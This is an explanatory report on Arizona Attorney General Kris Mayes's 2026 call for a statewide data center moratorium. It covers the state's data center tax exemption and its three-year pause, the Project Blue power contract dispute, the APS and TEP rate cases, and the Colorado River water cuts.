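# Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes's call for a statewide data center moratorium

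## How Arizona drew data centers, and who can stop one (2013 to July 2026)

On August 31, 2026, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat then running for re-election, called for a statewide moratorium on new data centers, a temporary legal halt to their approval and construction. In her office's press release, *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, she urged lawmakers and Governor Katie Hobbs to enact a moratorium that would last until the state has a plan for the industry's growth. Arizona does not yet have a moratorium. Mayes won re-election, and on December 3 she said her office would help draft a bill for the session that opens in January 2027, according to De Leon (2026) in *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*.

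### What a data center is, and how one keeps cool

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, along with the power and cooling equipment those computers need. The legal definition in Arizona, in the Arizona Legislature's *Computer data center tax relief; definitions*, is looser than that. Any part of a facility counts if its main use is to house working servers, so one campus can contain several data centers in the eyes of the law. (This matters when people start counting them.)

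The industry sizes data centers more by the electricity they demand, in megawatts (MW), than by floor area. Hyperscale data centers are very large ones, often built for AI, that can draw as much power as a small city, though the term has no fixed cutoff. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, said large data centers use up to 100 MW, which it equated with 100,000 homes, and that companies plan sites of 1,000 MW, or a gigawatt.

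Comparisons between data centers and homes depend on how household demand is measured. The Arizona Attorney General's Office equated 286 MW, the expected 2028 demand of a project near Tucson called Project Blue, with the power needed to cool about 57,000 homes. That is about five kilowatts per home, compared with MultiState's one. MultiState's figure appears to be a household's average draw over a year, while the Office's appears to be its draw while the air conditioner is running. Arizona utilities have to build enough capacity to meet demand during those hours.

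Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and cooling methods use different proportions of water and power to remove it. Evaporative cooling carries the heat off by evaporating water, which the operator has to keep replacing. Air cooling pushes the heat outdoors with fans and chillers, which are in effect very large air conditioners. It generally uses more electricity and less water, as Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* explained. Closed-loop cooling recirculates water or another fluid past the hot equipment, so the site loses little once the system is full. SpaceX told De Leon that the sealed system for Colossus 3, the data center it wants to build near Cochise in southeastern Arizona, needs a one-time fill of about 3 million to 6 million gallons.

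A closed loop only moves heat away from the chips, and another system has to get rid of it. Google's first Arizona data center, 30 miles east of downtown Phoenix, uses a closed loop for the chips and air-based chillers for the building. Kevin Thompson is a member of the Arizona Corporation Commission, the elected body that regulates investor-owned utilities. He said Google had originally proposed evaporative cooling there, and that many data centers in the state, perhaps all of them, are now switching to methods that use less water. If he is right, some of the strain is moving from the water supply to the power grid.

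### Who decides what

No single office in Arizona approves or rejects a data center. Zoning is usually the first step. If a site lacks the right zoning, the developer needs the city council (or the county, outside city limits) to rezone it or grant a special-use permit, which allows a use the zoning doesn't automatically permit. AZ AI Agenda, a newsletter on AI policy in the state, identified this step as the weak point of several projects. In December 2025 the council in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, unanimously refused to rezone land for a data center, even though former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it. On January 6, 2026, the council in Marana, near Tucson, unanimously approved a rezoning of two 300-acre parcels. Deseret News (2026) reported that opponents there planned a referendum, which could overturn the approval.

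Cities also write standing rules, and Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, lists several. Phoenix adopted zoning in December 2024 that steers data centers away from land the city wants for employers with more workers. Chandler allows them only in certain planning areas and requires noise studies. Mesa exempted existing projects but makes new ones seek a waiver. A city that tightens its rules takes some legal risk, because Proposition 207, a 2006 ballot measure, can require government to pay owners when a new land-use law lowers their property's value.

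A city's refusal also applies only within its limits. In August 2025 the Tucson City Council declined to annex the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex, or to supply it with water. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the developer went ahead with a plan to build outside the city limits, using power from Tucson Electric Power.

The Corporation Commission decides what that power costs where an investor-owned utility, such as Tucson Electric Power, supplies it. In a rate case, a utility asks the Commission for permission to change what customers pay. The Commission must also approve special contracts such as energy supply agreements, in which a utility and one large customer set the price and terms of that customer's power. Neither process decides whether a data center should exist, but a developer can build little without acceptable terms for power. In April 2025 Thompson, then the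 Commission's chairman, opened a proceeding on whether data centers should bear the full cost of the new plants and lines they need or share it with other customers. Snell & Wilmer called it the most consequential state-level proceeding for a project's economics.

The Commission has only partial authority over Salt River Project, a public power utility that serves much of the Phoenix area. Salt River Project's elected board sets its rates, so the Commission has no say over what the utility charges a data center. The utility still needs the Commission's approval for large power plants and transmission lines.

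The Arizona Department of Water Resources administers the state's groundwater law, which restricts pumping most tightly inside designated management areas, including those around Phoenix and Tucson. The department does not license data centers as such, and a developer that buys water from a city deals with the city. Sarah Porter, who directs the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University, told Axios that the state's water-planning rules have helped it manage data center growth better than some other states have, but that rural areas often have fewer protections.

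The federal government has mostly left these powers alone. A July 2025 presidential order opened some federal land to data centers, which could matter in Arizona, where the federal government owns roughly 39 percent of the land. But a December 2025 order that seeks to override many state AI laws exempts state rules on data center infrastructure. Snell & Wilmer warned that the exemption is only a policy directive and that Congress could still pass a broader law.

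The legislature and the governor can together change any state statute, and only they could impose a statewide moratorium by ordinary law. Governor Hobbs vetoed 174 bills in 2025. One, vetoed in April, would have exempted small nuclear reactors built alongside data centers from local zoning in less populous counties. Republicans held both houses through the 2026 session, and Democrats take over in January 2027. *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027* (Boan, 2026) described this as the party's first full control of state government in 60 years.

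The attorney general has no role in these approvals, and Mayes cannot declare a moratorium or overrule a county that grants a permit. She can use persuasion, and her office can enforce the state's environmental, air quality and nuisance laws. It can also take other state bodies to court, as it did over Project Blue's power contract, a case it announced in *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*. It can obtain money and promises from companies, too. In January 2026 it reached an $11 million settlement with Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox, to replace neighbors' dried-up wells. But these powers mostly apply to a particular company or decision, often after the fact. At the December town hall Mayes told residents that she did not have "more power than" the chairman of the county's Board of Supervisors, "especially on the front end."

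### The tax exemption

The state's main incentive for the industry was a tax break. Since 2013, owners and operators of certified data centers have paid no state, county or local sales or use tax on qualifying equipment. The statute covers servers and software, as well as generators, batteries, cooling towers and security systems. Larger data center tenants also qualify. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, handles certification. Under the terms on its *Computer Data Center Program* page, a new data center must reach $50 million of investment within five years in Maricopa or Pima County, home to Phoenix and Tucson, or $25 million anywhere else in the state.

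The exemption lasts ten years, or twenty for a "sustainable redevelopment project". Despite the name, a new building also qualifies if it costs at least $200 million and earns a recognized green-building certificate. A long exemption is worth more to data centers than to most industries because operators replace their servers every three to five years, so a single exemption can cover several sets of machines.

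All the Democrats and only a handful of Republicans voted for the exemption in 2013, according to AZ AI Agenda, probably because it was part of a budget that also expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. A Republican who represented the Chandler area had originally proposed the exemption. Lawmakers expanded the program in 2016, according to *Arizona's data center moratorium is only the beginning* (Cavero, 2026). They later extended it to cover applications through 2033, a change the Arizona Daily Star dates to 2023.

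For years the exemption cost very little. Axios' *Arizona lawmakers weigh ending tax break for data centers* (2026) reported Arizona Department of Revenue estimates of $1.4 million for 2020 and about $38.5 million for fiscal 2025. The latter figure is the source of the "$38 million" that politicians quoted through the spring. Focal News' *Arizona Data Center Tax Break Costs Soar 15,443% Since 2017* (2026) attributes a newer figure to the department: $55.9 million for the year that ended on June 30, 2026. The article has no byline, but the 45.1 percent annual increase it reports is consistent with the earlier $38.5 million estimate.

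It is harder to say whether the exemption caused the boom. Hobbs has argued that it served its purpose. Mark Stapp, a professor of real estate at Arizona State University, told KJZZ's *Centers of Attention* (2026) that available land, power and data lines drive the choice of a site, and that tax incentives do not really do so. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, agreed that those things matter but said a favorable and predictable tax climate does too. The history partly supports Stapp. Mark Bauer, a data center specialist at the real estate firm JLL, said Phoenix had been a backup location for companies whose main data centers were in places like California or Seattle, and that this began to change around 2005, eight years before the exemption. But by the spring of 2026, 38 states offered some incentive, so a company choosing between two good sites would have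 had reason to consider whether it would owe sales tax on its servers at each. The exemption probably influenced some close decisions, but nobody has shown how many.

The local benefits are just as disputed. Data centers employ few people for their size, so few workers spend money nearby. Micah Miranda, Chandler's economic development director, called the missing revenue the "sandwich tax", but noted that data centers generate a lot of tax through their utility bills. Chandler already has several data centers and is not seeking more. Buckeye, on the western edge of the Phoenix area, still wants them, and its mayor, Eric Orsborn, thought it unfair for the state to withdraw the incentive just as his city's turn came.

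### How many there are

In July 2026 Hobbs said Arizona had nearly 98 data centers in operation and 86 planned or under construction, according to ABC15's *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers*. Those figures total about 184. Mayes's office has a similar count of more than 180 operating, under construction or planned, which excludes Colossus 3. Neither count separates sites under construction from those only planned, and a halt on approvals would treat the two very differently.

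Data Center Map, an industry directory, counted 160 data centers in the Phoenix area alone, according to the Copper Courier's *Data center developers rush for Arizona tax breaks before three-year moratorium*. That is far more than Hobbs's figure for those operating in the whole state. The two counts most likely use different definitions of one data center (a building, a campus, a planned site), but the published numbers do not confirm this.

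Arizona's rank is just as unclear. Hobbs called it one of the top two data center markets in the world in January, then placed it in the top ten nationwide in July. Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026) ranks the state seventh in the country by number of data centers.

### The 2026 session and the tax-break pause

Hobbs had voted for the exemption as a state senator. In her State of the State speech on January 12, 2026, she asked lawmakers to repeal it. She also wanted a fee of a penny a gallon on the water data centers use, to pay for conservation and recycling. Her office expected the fee to raise about $6.5 million a year, which implies it would apply to about 650 million gallons annually.

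Some Republicans agreed with Hobbs. Days before her speech, Representative Neal Carter had introduced a bill to stop new applications for the exemption at the end of 2026 instead of 2033. Carter said constituents thought data centers were ugly and used a lot of water. Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman then seeking his party's nomination to run against Hobbs, backed the idea. Democrats had their own versions, including one from Representative Quantá Crews that would have kept the exemption for companies that paid for their own grid upgrades and reported their energy and water use every year.

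Unease about data centers was bipartisan well before Mayes made her request. Other Republican bills aimed to make building easier, but several failed even though Republicans controlled the legislature. According to MultiState, six Republicans joined Democrats to kill a bill that would have required local governments to include data centers and small nuclear reactors in their land-use plans. A proposal to map possible sites also failed, as did one to let utilities build power plants for data centers without an environmental review. The House narrowly passed two Republican bills, one to stop utilities from charging other retail customers for connecting data centers to the grid and one to prevent counties from blocking small reactors.

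It still did not produce a repeal. Ending a tax break counts as raising revenue, which in Arizona takes two-thirds of the legislature, and Carter conceded that those votes would be hard to find. The House majority leader, Michael Carbone, continued to support the subsidy. The Senate majority leader, John Kavanagh, gave a legal reason in *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break Freeze in Budget Deal* (Kirwan, 2026). He said the state had already promised the exemption to many companies for years ahead, and if it canceled those promises, "we'd be in court." That is a good argument against taking the exemption away from companies that have it, but Carter's bill would only have closed the program to new companies, so the two-thirds requirement looks like the bigger obstacle.

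The budget talks produced a three-year pause. Under the $18.3 billion budget Hobbs signed on June 13, the Commerce Authority may not accept applications for the exemption from July 1, 2026, until June 30, 2029, MultiState reported. The pause also covers renewals, but data centers that already hold a certificate keep it.

Officials and reporters called the tax-break pause a "moratorium", which can be confused with what Mayes later proposed. Under the pause, a company without a certificate can still build a data center but pays sales tax on its equipment. On July 7, Hobbs said, "Nobody's talking about a moratorium on data centers themselves." David Livingston, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, did not consider even the tax measure a significant policy change. Diorio disagreed and predicted that uncertainty about what happens in 2029 would slow investment.

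Cavero, a Democratic state representative, spread the projected saving of about $57 million over the three years. That is $19 million a year, about a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2026. The saving would not match the full cost because companies certified before July can still buy equipment tax-free.

The Commerce Authority told Axios, for *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026), that it received 113 applications for the tax break between June 15, the Monday after Hobbs signed the budget, and June 30. It had received 123 from August 2013 to June 14, 2026, and approved 83 of them. KJZZ, also citing the Commerce Authority, reported that 83 developments had benefited, which seems to refer to those approvals. They may represent fewer than 83 sites, because the law lets an owner split one facility into several data centers and certify each.

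The Commerce Authority and the industry both played down the rush. The authority said many of the late applications were for sites that already had a data center or for additional buildings at the same location. Russell Smoldon, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, guessed that close to half came from existing facilities and that most of the others came from landowners with no tenant and no firm plans. He doubted that most of those would lead to a building. LUCHA, an advocacy group that had pushed for full repeal, still expected the state to save at least $57 million. If the Commerce Authority approved the late applications at its past rate of about two in three, it would add about 76 certificates to the existing 83.

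Focal News' *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) gives a different number of approvals, 107, which does not match anything in the Commerce Authority's July figures. The headline uses 107 for the applications filed in the two-week rush, which the agency counted as 113, but the text uses it for the applications approved before the pause began. The number could be a running total of approvals, but only if the agency approved another 24 in the second half of June. It could also be a garbled report that 107 of the 113 late applications eventually succeeded, a far higher rate than the program's usual one. Until the Commerce Authority publishes a later count, the best available figure is 83 approvals as of mid-June.

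The rules do favor approval. The agency has 60 days to decide on an application, and under the statute, any application still undecided after that counts as approved. For those that arrived on June 30, the deadline was August 29, two days before Mayes asked for a halt to the data centers themselves.

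## Electricity bills and the Project Blue power contract (December 2025 to August 2026)

When Mayes called for the moratorium on August 31, 2026, one reason she gave was that data centers were "in part" responsible for higher electricity rates. By then her office was in court over the power contract for Project Blue, the data center complex near Tucson, and was opposing rate increases at Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility, and Tucson Electric Power (TEP). The contract dispute is about costs that customers could face from 2027 on, while the rate cases mostly concern money the utilities have already spent, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

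### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A regulated utility recovers its costs from its customers as a group. Those costs include fuel, staff and repairs, depreciation on its plants and lines, and a return for the lenders and shareholders who financed them. Building something new to serve a data center raises that total. In TEP's latest rate case, the return alone is about 7.1 percent a year on $4.3 billion of investment, or roughly $306 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Arizona regulators approve TEP rate hike* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

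The Corporation Commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. Some costs are easy to assign, like a substation that serves a single site. A power plant serves everyone, so the regulator needs a formula to divide its cost, and the choice of formula can shift a lot of money from one class's bills to another's. A data center runs day and night, so its share of all the electricity sold is larger than its share of demand on the hottest afternoon. It therefore pays less under a formula based on peak demand than under one based on total use.

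Even a fair division of costs depends on a forecast of the data center's power use. If the data center uses less power than forecast, or closes early, the utility still has to pay off the plant. Its shareholders cover the shortfall at first, but at the next rate case the utility can seek to recover it from the remaining customers.

This example leaves out fuel and uses round numbers that do not describe any Arizona utility. A utility serves only 500,000 households and a 300 MW data center. The plants and lines for the data center cost $1 billion, which the utility pays off at $100 million a year for 30 years. The data center pays the utility $100 million a year if it uses all 300 MW, and proportionally less if it uses less. The table shows the extra cost to each household with no minimum payment, and with a contract that makes the data center pay at least 80 percent of that $100 million.

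| Data center's use | Extra cost per household, no minimum | Extra cost per household, 80 percent minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, as forecast | $0 | $0 |
| 150 MW | $100 a year | $40 a year |
| None, because it has left | $200 a year | $40 a year while the contract runs, then $200 |

At half use, the data center pays $50 million a year and leaves $50 million for the households. The minimum raises its payment to $80 million, so the households owe only $20 million. But if the contract runs for ten years, the households face another twenty years of payments on the plant, unless the utility finds someone else to use it. A termination fee would help only temporarily. In this example, a $300 million fee would cover three years.

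A minimum payment doesn't fix a rate that was set too low. If the regulator's formula assigns the data center only $60 million of the $100 million, each household pays an extra $80 a year, even if the data center runs at full capacity for 30 years.

Households can also benefit. Suppose the utility already has spare power plants, so serving the data center adds only $60 million a year to its costs. If the data center still pays $100 million, the other $40 million can go toward costs the households were already paying, which could save each of them $80 a year. TEP made this kind of argument for Project Blue.

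### The Project Blue contract

The Commission approved TEP's energy supply agreement for Project Blue 4 to 1 on December 3, 2025, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *ACC greenlights energy agreement for TEP to power Project Blue data center* (2025). Mayes's office dates the decision to December 10, probably because the written order came out that day. TEP expected to start supplying the site in 2027 and to reach 286 MW by 2028. Nearly two dozen members of the public urged the commissioners to vote no, but the commissioners said they were deciding only whether TEP could supply the power.

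The agreement has the same kinds of protection as the example: the customer must pay a minimum bill regardless of how much power it uses, pay a fee if it ends the contract, and increase its demand on an agreed schedule. Beale Infrastructure, the developer, also promised to pay for two new transmission lines. TEP executives said Project Blue would bring in more revenue than it cost to serve and so would reduce other customers' rates.

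That prediction depends on whether TEP has spare capacity, which the two sides dispute. Erik Bakken, a senior vice president at TEP, said the utility would serve Project Blue from "existing resources and existing capacity". Mayes's office said the project would need new generating capacity, at other customers' expense. Commissioner Rachel Walden, who cast the vote against, argued in her dissent that the project could bring forward spending that TEP would otherwise not need for years, according to Western Water's *Arizona data centers raise power and water questions* (2026). Bakken and Walden could both be right, because if Project Blue uses TEP's spare capacity, TEP has to build a plant sooner for the next factory or subdivision, and Project Blue's contract might not require it to pay for that plant.

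Walden also doubted that there would be a data center at all. Amazon Web Services, the intended user, had withdrawn, and Beale told the Commission it was confident of finding another by 2027. The minimum bill offers protection only if the company that owes it, a Beale affiliate called Humphrey's Peak Power LLC, can pay. The Commission's staff partly addressed this risk, finding that financial security backs the termination penalties, according to KGUN 9's *ACC lets TEP energy supply agreement with Beale Infrastructure stand*. The remaining risk depends on the size of that security and of the minimum bill. Arizona Capitol Times' account gives neither figure, and Mayes's office complained that the agreement is "full of redactions".

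Mayes and the City of Tucson each asked for a rehearing. Priest's *Tucson and Mayes request hearing on Project Blue data center project* dates the two filings December 29 and 30. Plautz's *Arizona AG escalates data center fight over power prices* (2026) dates Mayes's filing January 5, which may be the day she announced it.

Mayes had two main objections. First, the contract allows rates to change "only upon the mutual agreement" of TEP and the customer, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Mayes argued that this lets the two companies move to a different rate schedule without the Commission, although the state constitution gives the Commission alone the power to set rates. Second, in *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*, her office said the Commission had approved the deal without knowing its full effect on customers. Her office wanted a full evidentiary hearing,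 in which the state and the city could subpoena witnesses and cross-examine them under oath.

The Commission did not act on the requests within 20 days, which automatically denied them under state law. It said the December decision had followed its standard procedure for such contracts. Its staff had concluded that the agreement would not shift costs to other customers or make the system less reliable, and could eventually lower fixed costs for most households. In *Attorney General Mayes Plans to Appeal ACC Decision*, her office replied that no outside party had been able to test the assumptions behind that conclusion. This complaint is reasonable because, in the illustrative example, whether households gain or lose depends almost entirely on the demand forecast and how much the utility has to build.

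Mayes appealed in Maricopa County Superior Court in February 2026 (Arizona Daily Independent, *AZ AG Appeals Corp Comm's Approval of Tucson Electric Power Data Center*, 2026). She asked the court to cancel the approval and send the contract back with instructions to remove the disputed provision. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

The clause may only stop either company from changing the price on its own, leaving the Commission's authority as it was. But in its first press release, Mayes's office called the clause a loophole for setting rates in secret, though it also said the agreement did not make clear whether the Commission would review such a change. In February the office again described a deal that let the two companies "quietly agree to set their own rates". TEP and Beale dispute her claims.

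If the problem is ambiguity, adding a sentence that requires the Commission's approval would fix it. Mayes could therefore win without changing the starting price, the minimum bill or the 286 MW. The lawsuit could settle an important question about the Commission's powers without resolving whether Project Blue will raise bills.

### The Commission's defense

The Commission maintains that large users already cover their costs. When Commissioner Kevin Thompson opened its inquiry into data center rates in April 2025, he said the industry was paying "its fair share" of new generation and infrastructure under existing rates (Garcia, 2025, *ACC Addresses Data Center Development; Ensure Customers are Financially Protected*). He presented the inquiry as a precaution against future growth. A year later he was slightly more guarded, saying that growth must pay for itself but that the Commission can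 only "mitigate the impact as much as we can" (The Copper Courier, 2026, *Trump's tech giants pledge to shield ratepayers doesn't cover biggest AZ data*).

The inquiry's first workshop took place on April 16, 2026. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) said afterward that the state had about two dozen operating data centers with more than 2,000 MW of capacity, and that more than 10,600 MW was planned. Hobbs's much higher count must use a different definition. TEP was not serving any data centers yet. It had Project Blue under contract, other prospects that would need about 800 MW, and another 8,000 to 10,000 MW of speculative projects in its queue.

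Utilities, consumer advocates and the Data Center Coalition all agreed at the workshop that large users should bear the costs they cause. They discussed several ways to make sure of it:

- a standard tariff (a published price with fixed terms) for every very large customer, combined with individual energy supply agreements
- a rule that data centers bring their own power or pay directly for new plants
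- money up front from prospective customers, so that speculative projects don't lead utilities to build too much
- "hook-up" fees, like those that new customers of some water companies pay

Nick Myers, who had become the Commission's chairman, also said that data centers could "help drive down rates" if prices were properly designed. The three big utilities made similar arguments to the Arizona Daily Independent, in *Arizona Utilities Say Data Centers Won't Raise Electric Bills*. A utility with high fixed costs benefits from selling more power if it doesn't have to build much to supply it, as in the last case of the example. APS also said its contracts with extra-large users include deposits, minimum bills and termination terms to protect other customers if a data center leaves.

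The agreement at the workshop lacked a way to measure whether large users were covering their costs. Lea Márquez Peterson, another commissioner, more or less conceded this in November. In *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*, she told Howland (2026) that commissioners had been saying for years that growth must pay for growth, and that customers now wanted proof.

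The Commission also discussed aligning state policy with the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, which President Trump promoted in March 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Oracle and Amazon Web Services signed it. They agreed to build, bring or buy the power they need, to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, and to pay for the power and infrastructure brought online for them whether they use it or not. Two further commitments cover local jobs and help for the grid in emergencies. The promise to pay regardless of use amounts to a 100 percent minimum payment. In the illustrative example, the households would pay nothing extra if the data center sat idle, for as long as the company honored that promise.

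The pledge is voluntary, although the Commission described it as a requirement enacted by executive order. The companies agree to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states. Tom Prezelski of Rural Arizona Action, an advocacy group, told The Copper Courier that the president could not enforce it and that the Commission was where these decisions mattered. Twenty-three governors also signed in support, but Hobbs did not. Her spokeswoman said there were too many unknowns to assess the pledge.

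Vermaland, Tract and EdgeCore Digital Infrastructure, the developers of Arizona's three largest projects, had not signed the pledge either. A company that did sign might rent space in their buildings, but the pledge refers to places where companies build data centers, so it is unclear whether it would cover rented space. A Commission tariff with the same terms would bind every data center that buys power from a utility whose rates the Commission sets. That would be a much stronger protection than the pledge, but the Commission had not adopted such a tariff by the time Mayes called for a halt.

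### The two rate cases

In 2025, APS asked for an average rate increase of 14 percent. Its proposal would raise residential rates by 16 percent and data center rates by 30 to 45 percent, The Copper Courier reported. Sierra Club's *Asleep at the Switch* (2026), which attacks the Commission's record, put the cost to the average household at $240 a year. Part of the money would pay for fire-resistant equipment and early wildfire warnings, according to Axios' *APS seeks 14% rate hike; Mayes calls it 'outrageous'* (2025). Thompson said APS was only trying to recover money it had already spent.

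TEP asked for a 13 percent increase, also in 2025. In October 2026 an administrative law judge recommended raising average residential bills by 11.2 percent (Kunichoff, 2026, *TEP rate case*). The Commission approved an increase 4 to 1 on November 17, with Márquez Peterson dissenting. The new rates took effect on December 1 and add about $13 a month to most residential bills (Cree, 2026, *Tucson Electric Power bills going up*). TEP calculated the increase at 9.4 percent before the Commission's last amendments. The Residential Utility Consumer Office, a state agency that represents households, put it at more than 11 percent for most households.

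TEP says none of its rate increase is due to Project Blue. *Regulators approve TEP rate increase and yearly rate reviews* (De Leon, 2026) reports that TEP told the Commission the project is outside the case, which uses costs through December 31, 2024. TEP also said Project Blue is paying for all of its own substation work. The dates support TEP's account, although the utility has an interest in giving it. TEP still served no data centers in April 2026, and the Commission approved its contract with Project Blue almost a year after the cutoff. TEP's chief executive, Susan Gray, pointed to $1.7 billion of spending on the grid since the previous rate case, including a large battery. To blame data centers for part of that spending, Mayes would need evidence that TEP did some of the work in anticipation of them.

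The APS case is harder to judge. APS said data centers accounted for about 5 percent of its peak demand in 2025. It has had a special rate for steady, heavy users since 2017, and said it wanted to update the rate so that these users would cover their increasing costs without a subsidy from households. The proposed increase of 30 to 45 percent for them, compared with 14 percent for the average customer, suggests that APS thought the old rate had fallen well below the cost of serving them. That supports Mayes. But APS also wanted an above-average increase from households. If its division of costs is right, households were also paying less than their share, and other customers were making up the difference.

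In October 2026, the Phoenix television station 12News used APS data to reach a different answer: roughly $587 million in costs tied to large users may have shifted to households and smaller businesses between 2023 and 2025, according to *ACC Chair Kevin Thompson's Industry Ties Raise Questions* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Climate Power. Mayes then asked the Commission to investigate, in *Attorney General Mayes Urges Arizona Corporation Commission to Investigate*. The analysis is the most direct evidence so far for her claim about APS, though it appeared nearly two months after she made the claim and covers all large users, not only data centers. The total is also uncertain because it depends on how one divides shared costs.

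Mayes's own experts, however, testified that APS needed an increase of only 3 percent and was asking customers for about $524 million a year in unnecessary shareholder profit, the Arizona Attorney General's Office said. The 12News figure comes to about $196 million a year. Even if that figure is correct and entirely due to data centers, it is well under half of what her experts attribute to profit. The comparison is rough because the 12News amount is past and the experts' amount is proposed.

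The 5 percent figure supports the same conclusion. If costs were proportional to peak demand, data centers would shift about 5 percent of APS's costs to other customers even if they paid nothing, and they do pay. The argument's weakness is that utilities build new plants to meet growth in demand. A group that makes up 5 percent of demand can account for a much larger share of that growth, and so for more of the new plants.

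National research is also inconclusive. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, treats large users as one of several interacting causes. It calls for more study of the question and cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in some US counties after their first data center arrived. E3's own analysis linked data center growth to higher capacity prices in PJM, a regional power market in the eastern United States that does not include Arizona's utilities.

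The record does not support Mayes's "in part" claim for TEP. The claim is plausible for APS, and the company's proposal to charge data centers much more gives it some support, but the published evidence does not show how large that part was. It was probably smaller than the part Mayes's office attributes to profit. Her argument is stronger as a warning about future bills. The Copper Courier reported an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, that data centers could use more than 20 percent of Arizona's electricity by 2030. The Commission has yet to settle on a standard way of charging for that growth.

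An administrative law judge issued a recommended decision in the APS case on November 27, and the Commission plans to vote on December 17 (Sult, 2026, *APS Rate Case Draft Decision Proposes Rejecting Solar Fee Increase*). The current commissioners will therefore decide the case before two new members take office in January (Chenoweth, 2026, *Arizona Corporation Commission must put Arizonans first*).

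In the TEP case, Mayes's office had proposed a separate rate for data centers. TEP objected that the evidence did not support one. On November 17, the commissioners unanimously chose Walden's narrower measure, which gives TEP and the other parties 180 days to propose when the utility should have to study what very large customers cost to serve. The deadline is around the middle of May 2027, the month TEP had expected Project Blue to come online.

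The Commission will also let TEP seek a rate adjustment every year, rather than wait for a full rate case to pass new costs on to customers. It will vote on each adjustment. Supporters expect smaller and steadier rate changes. Márquez Peterson argued that the wait for a rate case keeps TEP's spending in check. Mayes's office backed her attempt to block the new system, but the attempt failed 4 to 1. According to secwatch.observer, the yearly adjustments begin in 2028, when TEP expects Project Blue to be drawing its full 286 MW.

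## Water, heat and air in a desert state (summer 2026)

Ten days before Mayes called for the moratorium, the US Department of the Interior cut Arizona's supply of Colorado River water. She cited the cut in her statement, along with figures on how much water data centers use and how much they warm nearby neighborhoods. Her figures mostly match their sources, but some come from the top of a range, and her largest percentage covers far more than cooling.

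### The Colorado River cut

The Colorado River's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, both hit record lows in August 2026, after 26 years of drought and the lowest snowpack on record. On August 21, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed new rules for operating them, summarized in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The department's full text, *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), allows Arizona 2.04 million acre-feet of river water in both 2027 and 2028. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough for roughly three homes for a year.) Arizona's normal share is 2.8 million, so the cut is 760,000 acre-feet, or 27 percent. California loses 440,000 and Nevada 50,000.

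The 27 percent cut applies only to Arizona's Colorado River water, and the state also pumps groundwater and draws on other rivers. The change from 2026 is smaller than 27 percent because Arizona was already taking a cut of 512,000 acre-feet that year. That was 18 percent of its Colorado River supply but just under 8 percent of all the water it used, according to the Central Arizona Project's *Colorado River Reductions*. The new cut is about 12 percent of the state's total use. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) is correct about the growth in the cut, but the amount of river water Arizona may take falls by about 11 percent between 2026 and 2027.

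Most of the loss falls on the Central Arizona Project, the canal system that carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson. Federal law ranks water rights by age, and rights created after 1968, which include much of the canal's supply, are cut before California's older ones, according to Western Water's *Colorado River Plan sets framework for post-2026 cuts* (2026). Within the canal system, central Arizona's farms were first in line for the 2026 cut. The new cut reaches further, and AMWUA, an association of Phoenix-area cities, expected it to take 20 percent of the canal water that cities and industry hold under contract (*Colorado River's New Plan Buys Arizona Time, but It’s Not a Solution*).

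These numbers could still get worse. The split among the three states depends on an agreement between them. If they don't reach one, the Secretary would divide the shortage under existing law, which would probably give Arizona a larger share of the cuts. The states also plan to leave at least another 700,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead over the two years, at least 300,000 of it from Arizona by AMWUA's count. After 2028, the ten-year framework behind the rules allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year across the three states, more than double the present 1.25 million. Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026) described the August decision as likely the best case for Arizona, at least for now. Opponents challenged the framework in court almost immediately, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*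 (2026).

Taps are not expected to run dry in 2027. Phoenix-area water managers told WNYC for *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* that they have solid but expensive backup plans. The shortage is a good reason to ask which new water users Arizona can supply. How strongly it supports a moratorium on data centers depends on how much water they use.

### What one data center uses

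Mayes said data centers can use tens or hundreds of millions of gallons a year for cooling. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, found that reported withdrawals range from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day. A typical site consumes 74 percent of what it withdraws, leaving the rest available to other users. The cooling method explains much of the range in withdrawals. A large data center that cools by evaporation can use up to 4 million gallons a day, while operators of some air-cooled sites with closed loops claim to use less than 10 million in a whole year, according to The Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much* (2026).

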